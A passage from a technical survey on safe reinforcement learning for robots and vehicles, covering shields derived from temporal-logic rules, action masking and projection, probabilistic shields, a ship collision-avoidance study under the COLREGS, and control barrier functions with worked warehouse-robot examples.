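With one obstacle, the team trained with SafeDiSTL brought the box to its goal without contact about five times as often as the team trained with equal costs. It still hit the obstacle in 18% of runs, although the rule allows no contact. With three obstacles, it hit something in more than 80% of runs, slightly more often than the team trained with equal costs. In ship experiments, agents trained on rewards alone also collided, which is one reason to block unsafe actions directly.

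The method did better at controlling traffic between seven city regions, where the rule limited the number of vehicles in the centre. It cut the time spent above the limit to 0.3% of what it was without a constraint and kept 71.4% of the completed trips. Two established constrained methods reduced the overload about as much but kept less than half of the trips.

SafeDiSTL measures how strongly a robot influenced the outcome but not in which direction, so a robot that pushed the box away from the pillar can receive as much of the cost as one that pushed it closer. Zheng and colleagues suggest including the direction in future work. They also note that the necessary derivatives may be hard to obtain when robots and objects touch a lot, such as when robots carry a box.

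## How can unsafe actions be blocked during training?

An agent trained with rewards and costs can still break a rule while it learns. A shield between the agent and the motors blocks unsafe actions from the first training run. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents from what they describe as a 2015 add-on for ordinary systems. Their shield must guarantee that the rule is followed while interfering as little as possible, so it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

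### From a formula to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training starts, in five steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton with a state "violated".
2. An engineer writes a coarse model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. The model must include everything that can really happen, but it doesn't need probabilities, and it can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule.
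3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. In each round the surroundings make any move the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches "violated".
4. The program finds all the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, however the surroundings move. Together they form the winning region, which is a control-invariant set for the combined system.
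5. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the surroundings do next.

For example, in a small version of the warehouse, a robot drives towards a pillar on a floor divided into cells, at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step, it first brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 1, and then moves. The rule is G(gap ≥ 1), where the gap is the number of cells to the pillar.

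At gap 1 and speed 2, the robot can only brake to speed 1, and it then moves one cell and breaks the rule. That state is lost. Every other state with a gap of at least 1 can be saved. At speed 1, the robot can stop before it moves. At speed 2 and a gap of 2 or more, it can slow to speed 1, move one cell and stop in the next step. The winning region therefore contains all the permitted states except one, and these are the allowed actions:

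| Gap | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | none (lost) |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

At gap 3 and speed 1, accelerating takes the robot to gap 1 at speed 2. The rule still holds at that moment, so a program that checked only the next state would allow the action. The shield blocks it because no later action could keep the robot from breaking the rule.

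The surroundings have had no moves in this game so far because the pillar stays still. Now suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. A gap of 2 at speed 2 then also becomes a losing position, since the robot may cover two cells while braking. At speed 1, the robot may now accelerate only if the gap is at least 6, instead of 4. The shield enforces this limit even if the robot slides only once in a thousand moves, because the game ignores probabilities.

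### A rule with memory

The main example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To protect the valve, the agent must also wait three seconds after opening or closing it before changing it again, so the shield has to keep track of past actions as well.

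The model has 100 states, one for each litre. The automaton has six, which record whether the valve is open and whether it has changed recently. Multiplying the two and adding two special states gives a game with 602 states. A desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when there are more than 93 litres of water, since the water could rise by six litres before the agent may close the valve again.

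One of the two special states is "violated". The other represents anything the model rules out, such as an inflow of 3 litres per second. The game counts reaching this state as a win for the agent, because a hard guarantee covers only what the model allows.

The guarantee that the shield interferes as little as possible also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is at least one environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which taking that action would leave some chance of a violation whatever the agent did later. The real environment may be safer, in which case the shield blocks some actions unnecessarily.

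### Masking, replacement and projection

A designer who knows which actions are safe must still decide what to do when the agent selects an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues sort the options into three methods. Suppose the full-scale warehouse robot is 1.65 m from the pillar and driving towards it at 2 m/s. Its acceleration can range from −2 to 1 m/s², but by the clearance calculation only values up to about −0.48 m/s² are safe. The untrained agent selects full acceleration, 1 m/s².

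| Method | What happens | Command in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can choose only among safe actions | the agent's choice between −2 and −0.48 m/s² |
| Replacement | A program substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one | −2 m/s², or a random value between −2 and −0.48 m/s² |
| Projection | A program moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one | −0.48 m/s² |

Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of actions. Suppose that in the small game, at gap 3 and speed 1, the agent's network assigns a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding its speed and 10% to braking. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and scales up the other two, to 75% for holding and 25% for braking. The program has to test every action at every step, so the work grows with the length of the list.

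Krasowski and colleagues found no existing masking method for continuous commands and proposed one that rescales the full range of commands to fit within a safe range. It works only if both ranges have the same centre. The robot's full range is centred on −0.5 m/s², so the mask in the example could allow only values between about −0.52 and −0.48 m/s², and the agent could not brake harder even though doing so would be safe.

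Replacement needs less calculation. The shield tests only the action the agent has chosen, and if that action is unsafe, it can substitute a fixed fallback such as full braking. Replacement also works on a finished policy, even if it was trained without a shield. The drawback is that the substitute may do little to advance the agent's goal. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

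Projection changes the agent's choice the least, but it can leave the agent with few safe actions in the next step. After braking at only 0.48 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the robot is exactly at the limit from which it can still stop, so its only safe action in the next step is full braking. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row left the agent with hardly any choice. At the limit, small rounding errors can also make the search for the nearest safe action fail, so projection needs a fallback.

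### What should the agent learn from a blocked action?

When the agent proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the training algorithm receives a reward for braking. It can credit this reward to braking or to the proposed acceleration, or it can penalize the proposal.

If the agent proposes an unsafe action and that action is credited with the reward earned by the shield's safe replacement, the agent has no incentive to avoid unsafe actions. Penalizing unsafe actions discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

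The learning algorithm can still find the best policy among those the shield permits. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the combined one. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues assumes that the agent can observe the shield's internal state and that the probabilities with which the shield picks substitute actions don't change over time.

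Krasowski and colleagues tested the blocking methods and the ways of assigning credit on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor in place despite disturbances. They ran each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm, using the same set of safe states throughout. The protected agents never left this set, while unprotected agents still did after their training had converged.

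On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and required fewer interventions than projection. With both methods, a constant penalty for each rejected proposal led to fewer rejections and to rewards above the average of the unprotected agents. Crediting the reward to the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suspect that replacement changes the action so much that the agent would rarely have chosen the new one. This matters for algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which are designed to learn from data generated by the current policy.

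A penalty does not always help. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit several regions of a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty found the best route. Perhaps the best route ran so close to the obstacle that the penalties taught the other agents to avoid it. The pendulum and quadrotor tasks had no obstacles, so they provide little evidence about which method would work best in a warehouse. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

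### Two ships on a collision course

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) gives the most detailed test of blocking with real traffic rules. It trains an agent to steer a simulated container ship under the COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships are on a collision course in a crossing or overtaking encounter, these rules decide which ship must give way and require the other to keep its course and speed. If the ships meet head-on, both must turn to the right.

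Krasowski and Althoff wrote the rules as formulas. For a ship that has to give way to a crossing one, the formula is roughly

G(crossing → F[0,130] evasiveTurn ∧ F[60,200] ¬collisionCourse)

with times in seconds. It reads "always, if a crossing encounter begins and persists, the ship makes an evasive turn within 130 seconds, and at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds it is no longer on a collision course". An encounter counts as persistent if it lasts for a minute. The formula for the ship that has to keep its course uses "until":

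G(keepCourse → (noTurning U ¬keepCourse))

The other ship may ignore its duties, and for this case the COLREGS require a last-minute manoeuvre. The corresponding formula is new in this study:

G(emergency → (emergencyManoeuvre U resolved))

An emergency begins if the other ship could hit the agent's ship within the next three minutes, assuming the agent holds its course. A program checks this by calculating every position the other ship could reach with speeds up to 10 m/s and accelerations up to 0.045 m/s². The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, heading away and more than 350 m (twice the length of the agent's ship) distant. The emergency rule takes priority over all the others, and the rule about keeping course has the lowest priority.

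To enforce the formulas, Krasowski and Althoff use a statechart, a diagram of modes with conditions for switching between them. They prove that the statechart matches the formulas and their priorities. The agent has 49 actions. One is the emergency manoeuvre, and the others each combine an acceleration with a turning rate. The mode determines the mask:

| Mode | Actions the agent may choose |
|---|---|
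| No encounter | all except the emergency manoeuvre |
| Keep course and speed | only "no acceleration, no turn" |
| Give way (head-on, crossing or overtaking) | turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | only the emergency manoeuvre |

To verify a manoeuvre, the program looks for turns that change the ship's direction by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, so that the other crew can recognise what the ship is doing. If the turn alone doesn't resolve the encounter, the program tries to extend it for up to 200 seconds, by turning further or continuing straight ahead. It accepts a plan if the two ships never touch and are no longer on a collision course at the end. For safety, the calculation treats the other ship as larger than it is, and it assumes that ship keeps its course and speed. The agent then chooses among the accepted plans.

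In an emergency, a fixed controller takes over. It turns the vessel 90 degrees away from a ship coming almost straight at it. If the other ship approaches from behind and a short burst of speed is certain to be enough, the controller accelerates. Otherwise it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. The COLREGS don't define which manoeuvre minimises the risk, so Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that this controller does. Their proof therefore covers only compliance with the formulas, but they also observed no collisions in their tests.

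Serious encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 artificial ones and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. They trained three types of agent with PPO, ten of each. The baseline agent received a penalty for collisions. The rule-rewarded agent also received a reward for following the COLREGS, the usual approach at the time. The safe agent had the same reward function as the rule-rewarded agent, plus the mask. During training, the safe agents never collided or broke a rule. The other two types collided in about 5% of runs, and this rate hardly fell as they learned.

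These are the results on the artificial test encounters:

| Agent | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Time in emergency mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-rewarded | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Safe | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |
| Baseline, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-rewarded, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |

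Rewarding agents for following the rules made little difference to safety. These agents still broke the rules more than twice per run and collided almost as often as the baseline agents. The mask eliminated both rule violations and collisions, but agents with the mask reached the goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-rewarded ones. For a container ship, the added safety seems worth the lower success rate.

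Adding the mask only after training nearly halved the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask led the agents into situations they had rarely or never encountered in training. A designer who plans to use a shield in operation should therefore probably train with it too, even in a simulator where collisions do no harm.

The effect nearly disappeared on 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast. The rule-rewarded agents reached 84.7% of their goals without the mask and 82.4% with it. The safe agents reached 78.2%, and with the mask, success rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree among the three types of agent. These encounters were also easier. Without the mask, 0.41% of runs ended in a collision, which would be two out of 490.

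Several assumptions limit what the study shows about real ships. The agent observes the other ship without error. Each encounter has only one other ship, because the COLREGS can contradict themselves when there are more. In the artificial encounters, the other ship holds an almost constant course, so it doesn't give way even when it should. This makes the tests hard in one respect, but the tests leave out ships that suddenly turn the wrong way.

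### Allowing a small risk

A hard shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the brakes can fail in the model, no speed above zero is safe near a pillar, so the shield will stop the robot permanently. A probabilistic shield blocks only actions whose risk is too high. For each state and action, a program calculates the probability of a violation within some number of steps, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action. PCTL formulas can express this kind of query, and standard tools can compute the result if the model includes probabilities.

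The designer then needs a threshold. Suppose the robot has three actions in each of two states:

| State | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Crowded aisle | 2% | 3% | 9% |

A fixed 1% limit on risk works in the open aisle but blocks every action in the crowded one, where the robot must still choose an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. If the designer permits up to twice the lowest risk, the robot may brake or hold its speed in the crowded aisle. In the open aisle it may only brake, although holding its speed there is much safer than any action in the crowded aisle. A relative limit always leaves at least one action, but it does not cap the total risk.

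Risks add up over many decisions, so a designer who wants to guarantee something about a whole run has to limit its total risk.

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) presents a method for formulas with deadlines. It keeps the probability of satisfying the formula above a chosen level in every training episode, including the first. The agent may explore only while it can still meet the deadline with enough certainty. For example, suppose a robot is three cells from a shelf that it must reach by the deadline with a probability of at least 95%. Each move succeeds with a probability of 90%, and a failed move leaves the robot where it is.

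| Steps left | Probability of reaching the shelf in time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 94.8% |
| 3 | 72.9% |

With six steps left, the robot can explore for one step, since five are enough. With five left, it has to set off, because another step of exploring would lower the probability to below 95%. If its first moves succeed, it may gain enough time to explore again.

Both approaches need some knowledge of the probabilities before training. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the agent estimates them during training. It also estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps and avoids actions that seem too risky. It becomes less cautious as its estimates improve. The method is weakest early in training, when the agent has little experience and its estimates depend mostly on the designer's assumptions.

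According to Krasowski and colleagues, probabilistic methods are especially useful when measurement errors and disturbances cannot be firmly bounded. However, these methods will fail to block some unsafe actions.

### Size, models and exploration

A common complaint about shields is that the game becomes too large. Each added quantity multiplies its size, as with the grids of reachability analysis, and so does the number of states in the automaton. Suppose the warehouse model covers one pillar and one person, with distances up to 10 m in steps of 0.1 m and speeds up to 2 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s. Combined with the twelve-state automaton for slowing down near people, the model has about 2.5 million states, and it doesn't yet include steering. Krasowski and colleagues regard shields built from LTL formulas as practical only for small, discrete state spaces.

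The size of the game depends only on what matters for the rule, though. If the distance rule concerns only the gap and the speed, the shield can ignore the robot's other data, such as its camera images and its map of the shelves. Alshiekh and colleagues used this approach on a simulated car with a neural network as its policy, and a program built the shield in two seconds. A designer can also avoid solving the whole game in advance. The ship's program checks manoeuvres only for the current encounter, which works in a continuous state space. But it has to finish the calculation before each decision, and it needs a fallback if it finds no safe manoeuvre.

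Another objection is that a shield requires a model, when reinforcement learning is attractive because it works without one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable. If an action's safety depends on the surroundings, someone has to supply information about how it does before the agent acts, or the agent can only find out by making mistakes. The model can be much simpler than a simulator, however. The tank's model, for example, leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

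The evidence is mixed on whether shielding slows learning by limiting exploration. In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. Krasowski and colleagues also found that protected agents learned about as fast as unprotected ones or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to choose from. But they point out that an agent sometimes learns useful things about its surroundings from unsafe actions. The safe ship agents may have missed some of this learning, as they reached fewer goals than the rule-rewarded agents, which Krasowski and Althoff attribute partly to their having less freedom to explore.

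A shield may run out of safe actions. If it looks only one step ahead, it can let the robot reach states where even full braking breaks the rule. A shield is called realizable if it can always find a safe action. Shields built by solving a finite game are realizable as long as the system starts in the winning region and the model is correct. For continuous states and commands, realizability needs a separate proof.

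*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for checking before deployment that the shield will have a safe command in every state. The method also covers some rules that depend on past states, such as a rule against driving in loops. The ship study by Krasowski and Althoff has no such proof yet. They had to tune the time limits in their formulas by hand, because a ship that detects an encounter too late can end up in an emergency in the middle of a correct evasive turn. They suggest that a theorem prover could check the chosen values, but they expect this to be difficult with continuous states and actions.

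## How can steering and braking commands be corrected to keep the distance?

A robot that chooses its speed and steering from a continuous range has infinitely many actions, so a program cannot test them one by one. Control barrier functions instead turn the distance rule into a limit on the command. If the agent's command exceeds the limit, a small optimisation program called a safety filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The filter works as a shield that uses projection.

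### The barrier condition

A barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative otherwise. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive factor chosen by the designer. In words, h may fall no faster than α times its own value. With α = 1 per second, h may fall by up to 2 per second when it is 2, and by only 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the state cannot leave the safe set.

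The proof takes two lines. The rate of change of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. This product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

which may approach zero but never becomes negative.

The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, at least one command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. This makes the safe set control-invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, presents these functions as the counterpart of control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to steer a system towards a target and keep it there.

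### A robot that sets its speed

Suppose first that the warehouse robot could change its speed instantly. The barrier is then h = d − 0.5, and driving straight at the pillar makes it fall at the robot's speed v. The condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

At a distance of 1.5 m and with α = 1 per second, the limit is 1 m/s. If the agent requests 2 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s to the motors. The limit drops to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m.

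When the pillar is off to one side, the filter can steer as well as slow down. It solves

minimise |u − u_req|² subject to the barrier condition

where u_req is the velocity the agent requests and u the one the robot executes. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under linear conditions, and computers solve such programs quickly. With a single condition, there is even a closed formula. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use it to avoid running a solver at every training step. A command that satisfies the condition stays as it is. Otherwise, the filter removes just enough of the part that points at the obstacle.

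For example, let the nearest point of the pillar lie in the direction (0.8, 0.6), with h = 1 m. The agent requests the velocity (2, 0) m/s, which brings the robot closer at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 m/s. The limit is 1 m/s, so the filter subtracts 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) and gets (1.52, −0.36) m/s. The robot slows down a little and turns away from the pillar.

### A robot that sets its acceleration

The actual warehouse robot needs time to change speed, so its command is an acceleration a. The plain distance d − 0.5 no longer works as a barrier because it falls at the rate v whatever the acceleration, so the condition contains no command for the filter to correct. At 2 m/s with α = 10 per second, the condition holds until the robot is 0.7 m from the pillar, and the filter would let it accelerate until then. The robot then needs 1 m to brake but has only 0.2 m left before the half-metre line.

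The remedy is to subtract the braking distance, which gives the margin from the reachability calculation:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

This barrier changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), which does depend on a. At 2.0 m and 2 m/s, h is 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. With α = 1 per second, the condition is

2(1 + a/2) ≤ 0.5

so a has to be −1.5 m/s² or lower. If the agent requests full acceleration, the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead. Full braking, a = −b, keeps h constant, so the robot always has a permitted command as long as it starts in a safe state.

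The factor α determines how early the filter intervenes:

| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 2.0 m and 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 m/s² |
| 2 | −1 m/s² |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 m/s² (no restriction) |

According to the clearance formula for braking, the robot may accelerate fully from 1.81 m at this speed, so α = 1 is far more cautious than necessary. With α = 10, the filter allows full acceleration from 1.80 m, which is slightly too close because of sampling.

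Designers who have no braking formula can use high-order barrier functions, a general method that applies the condition repeatedly until the command appears (*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, 2023). For the robot, the first round turns d − 0.5 into α₁(d − 0.5) − v, and the second round uses this quantity as the barrier. With α₁ = 1 per second, the robot has to be at least 2.5 m away at 2 m/s, a metre more than with the braking barrier. With α₁ = 2 per second, it could come closer but might have to brake at 4 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. The method doesn't take the strength of the brakes into account, so the designer has to check separately that they can deliver the required braking.

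Inside the slow zone, the speed limit itself gives a usable barrier, h = 0.5 − v, because acceleration changes speed directly. The condition is a ≤ α(0.5 − v). Outside the zone, at speeds above 0.5 m/s, the barrier has to include the distance s to the boundary:

h = s − (v² − 0.5²)/(2b)

The quadratic program can handle the pillar and the slow zone together by including one condition for each.

### Rules that change during a trip

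These barriers enforce "always". Rules about order need barriers that the program can switch on and off, and an automaton can control the switching. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, add trap states to the automaton to serve as the state "violated". In each automaton state, a program looks up which predicates would lead into a trap and builds barriers that keep them false. In one example, a robot has to visit region c before region a or b. Barriers surround a and b until the robot reaches c, then disappear, and the two regions become possible goals.

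The same automaton supplies the agent's reward and picks the next goal. A control Lyapunov function then pulls the robot towards that goal, and the robot executes the sum of the agent's command, this pull and the barrier's correction. Li and Belta tested this with a simulated robot that had to visit one of two goals and then a third, and stay inside a channel until it got there. With the barrier, the robot never left the channel during training. Two obstacles moved in ways the robot couldn't predict, so they had no barriers, and the agent had to learn from its reward to avoid them. Robots with the channel barrier passed closer to these obstacles because they couldn't leave the channel to dodge them.

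Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, used automaton barriers with two real robots, one cooking hot dogs and the other serving them. The formulas required the arms to stay inside a box and out of an ellipsoid around the grill. The researchers trained the policies in simulation. The policies output paths for the hands instead of motor commands, so they worked on the real robots without further training.

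Another approach splits the formula into an "always" part, which the barrier enforces, and a task, which the agent learns. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) does this for LTL tasks that may go on forever, such as visiting two places repeatedly. It assumes that the task never conflicts with the safety rule. In the warehouse, a box left 0.3 m from the pillar would break this assumption.

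### Deadlines and moving targets

A barrier that depends on time can include a deadline. For a robot that has to reach a shelf, h could be the time left minus the travel time to the shelf. As the deadline approaches, the set of states with h ≥ 0 shrinks towards the shelf. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, use time-varying barriers to make several agents satisfy STL formulas without a central controller. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) constructs such a barrier from a single expert demonstration, and the formula holds if the barrier stays positive.

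Yüksel and colleagues go further and let the robot make several timed visits to moving targets. They assume that the robot sets its velocity directly and that a disturbance can slow it by at most a known amount. The robot can observe each target's position and speed, but not where it will go. For each target, the barrier is the time left minus the worst-case time the robot needs to visit all the targets up to and including that one.

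Say the robot can drive at 1.2 m/s and a disturbance can take away 0.2 m/s, which leaves 1 m/s. It has 20 s to reach a charger 10 m away that moves at up to 0.2 m/s. The charger could be 14 m away by the deadline, so the barrier is 20 − 14 = 6 s. The robot can spend this time exploring. Training then works as follows:

1. The program picks a random starting state from which the robot can make all its visits on time, and works out an order for them. It prefers orders with few repeat visits because they leave more time for exploration.
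2. At each step, the agent proposes a velocity. The program computes the barriers for the remaining visits and uses the smallest.
3. A quadratic program finds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.
4. When the robot reaches a target, the program removes it from the list. If the next visit can be to either of two targets, the program chooses the one with the larger barrier value.
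5. The agent learns from the corrected velocities. Its reward concerns only its main job, which in the tests was to reach a region and monitor it.

In the first test, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of cases throughout training. In the second, it also had to reach two randomly moving targets on time and stay at each for ten steps, and it satisfied the formula in 95.2% of cases. Both agents collected less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to interrupt their main task.

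Yüksel and colleagues treat the formula as a hard constraint, but the agent still succeeds in only 95.2% of attempts. Most failures were late arrivals. The quadratic program has a slack variable ε that lets it violate the barrier condition, for a large penalty, when the robot cannot drive fast enough. They prove that the delay is at most ε/α, but this bound is useful only if we know how large ε can become. Reaching the charger a few steps late may be acceptable, but with a barrier for distance, the same slack would let the robot get too close to the pillar.

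### What correction does to learning

If the filter changes a command, the agent may learn from an action that the robot never took. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) address this in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* by training a second network to predict the sum of all earlier corrections. They add its output to the agent's proposal, so the next round of learning starts from roughly what the robot did. The filter then corrects only what is still unsafe.

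The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overstated the pendulum's length and mass by 40%, and the program learned the difference from data during training. The pendulum never left the permitted range. Under the first policy, it stayed near the edge of the range, and only the filter kept it from leaving. By the last policy, the filter no longer needed to make corrections.

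In the second test, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. The agent never broke this distance rule with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still stayed safe, so the filter's protection doesn't depend on how well the agent learns.

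Can engineers remove the filter once training is over? Yang and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Besides the filter, they used a reward that penalises proposals for breaking the barrier condition and for differing from the filtered command. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Used in training | Filter during the test | Goal reached |
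|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and barrier reward | no | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | no | 91.9% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one, apparently because it had learned to rely on it. Agents seem to learn mostly from the barrier reward, since adding the filter in training raised success without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points. The difference grew to 4.1 points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. Training with the filter also prevented violations while the agent was still learning.

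Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran them without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's command would have driven it into them. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed 0.3 m steps, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. Yang and colleagues left out the filter partly because noisy position estimates make it hard to use on a real robot. But in the navigation test, 7.3% of runs failed without the filter and 1.0% with it, so the filter should probably stay wherever a collision could injure someone.

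### Finding a barrier and combining several

All these methods need a valid barrier. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption and note that finding a suitable safe set takes a lot of computation. If the set is wrong, the robot can reach states in which no command satisfies the condition. Their program also has a slack variable, and they prove that when the slack is small, the robot leaves the safe set only slightly. But the slack isn't always small. In the lost state at 1.0 m and 2 m/s, for example, the filter can do no more than brake fully.

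Learning the model of motion from data doesn't always produce a working filter either. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a filter in six simulated environments. On a quadrotor, the lowest barrier value per run stayed positive, at about 0.24 to 0.36. On Walker and HalfCheetah, two legged robots with a speed limit, it was about −7.8 and −18.8 and did not improve during training. The filter's allowance for model error was so large there that its condition no longer restricted the commands. A designer can check this allowance directly, and it correctly predicted in which environments the filter would work.

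Even valid barriers can conflict. Suppose the robot stands in a narrow aisle with one forklift 1.0 m ahead and another 1.0 m behind, both approaching at 1 m/s. With α = 1 per second, each gap may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s. The robot must therefore reverse at 0.5 m/s or more to satisfy the barrier for the forklift ahead, and drive forward at 0.5 m/s or more to satisfy the barrier for the one behind. No command can do both, even if the robot's motors had no limits.

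*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a solution to a program with several barriers. Srinivasan and Coogan (2019), in *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, translate LTL formulas into a sequence of quadratic programs and offer two ways to avoid conflicts, which are merging several barriers into one function and ranking them by priority. A ranking gives the trapped robot a command to execute, but one of the forklifts will still come too close. Yang and colleagues use only the nearest obstacle at each step, so there is always just one condition to satisfy. But a correction away from that obstacle can push the robot towards another, which may be one reason the filtered robot reached its goal in 99.0% of tests rather than all of them.

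### Between two samples

The proof that h stays positive requires the condition to hold at every instant, but the warehouse robot checks it only every 0.1 s. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only at sampling times does not guarantee safety.

The braking barrier can fail to keep the distance. If the robot stands exactly on the half-metre line and the agent requests full acceleration, the filter lets the command through, because at v = 0 the barrier's rate of change is zero for any a. After 0.1 s the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s and the filter brakes, but the robot stops 7.5 mm over the line. Now h is negative, and at a standstill every command violates the condition by the same amount, so a program with slack passes on the agent's request again. The robot creeps forward 7.5 mm every 0.2 s and touches the pillar after about 13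 seconds.

To prevent this, the filter can predict h at the next sample instead of using its present rate of change. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves safety at all times by limiting how much h may change from one sample to the next and adding a margin for what happens in between. Another option is to accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state stays within a slightly larger set if the error from holding each command is small, which fast sampling can ensure. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds the safe set around a backup controller that also updates only at the samples. For the warehouse robot, the backup controller could apply full braking in steps of 0.1 s.

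The sampling interval also limits α. Yang and colleagues require α times the interval to be at most 1, so α can be at most 10 per second for the warehouse robot. With α = 20, a robot that sets its speed directly could approach the line at 2 m/s from 0.1 m away and be 0.1 m past it one step later. Training simulators usually have steps of 0.01 s or less, so this problem is easier to miss before the robot drives on a real floor.

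### Getting stuck

A filter can keep the robot safe and still prevent it from ever reaching the shelf. Suppose the shelf is directly behind the pillar and the agent always commands a velocity straight towards the shelf. The filter reduces the forward speed as the robot approaches the pillar. This is enough to keep the distance, so the filter adds no sideways motion and the robot stops in front of the pillar.

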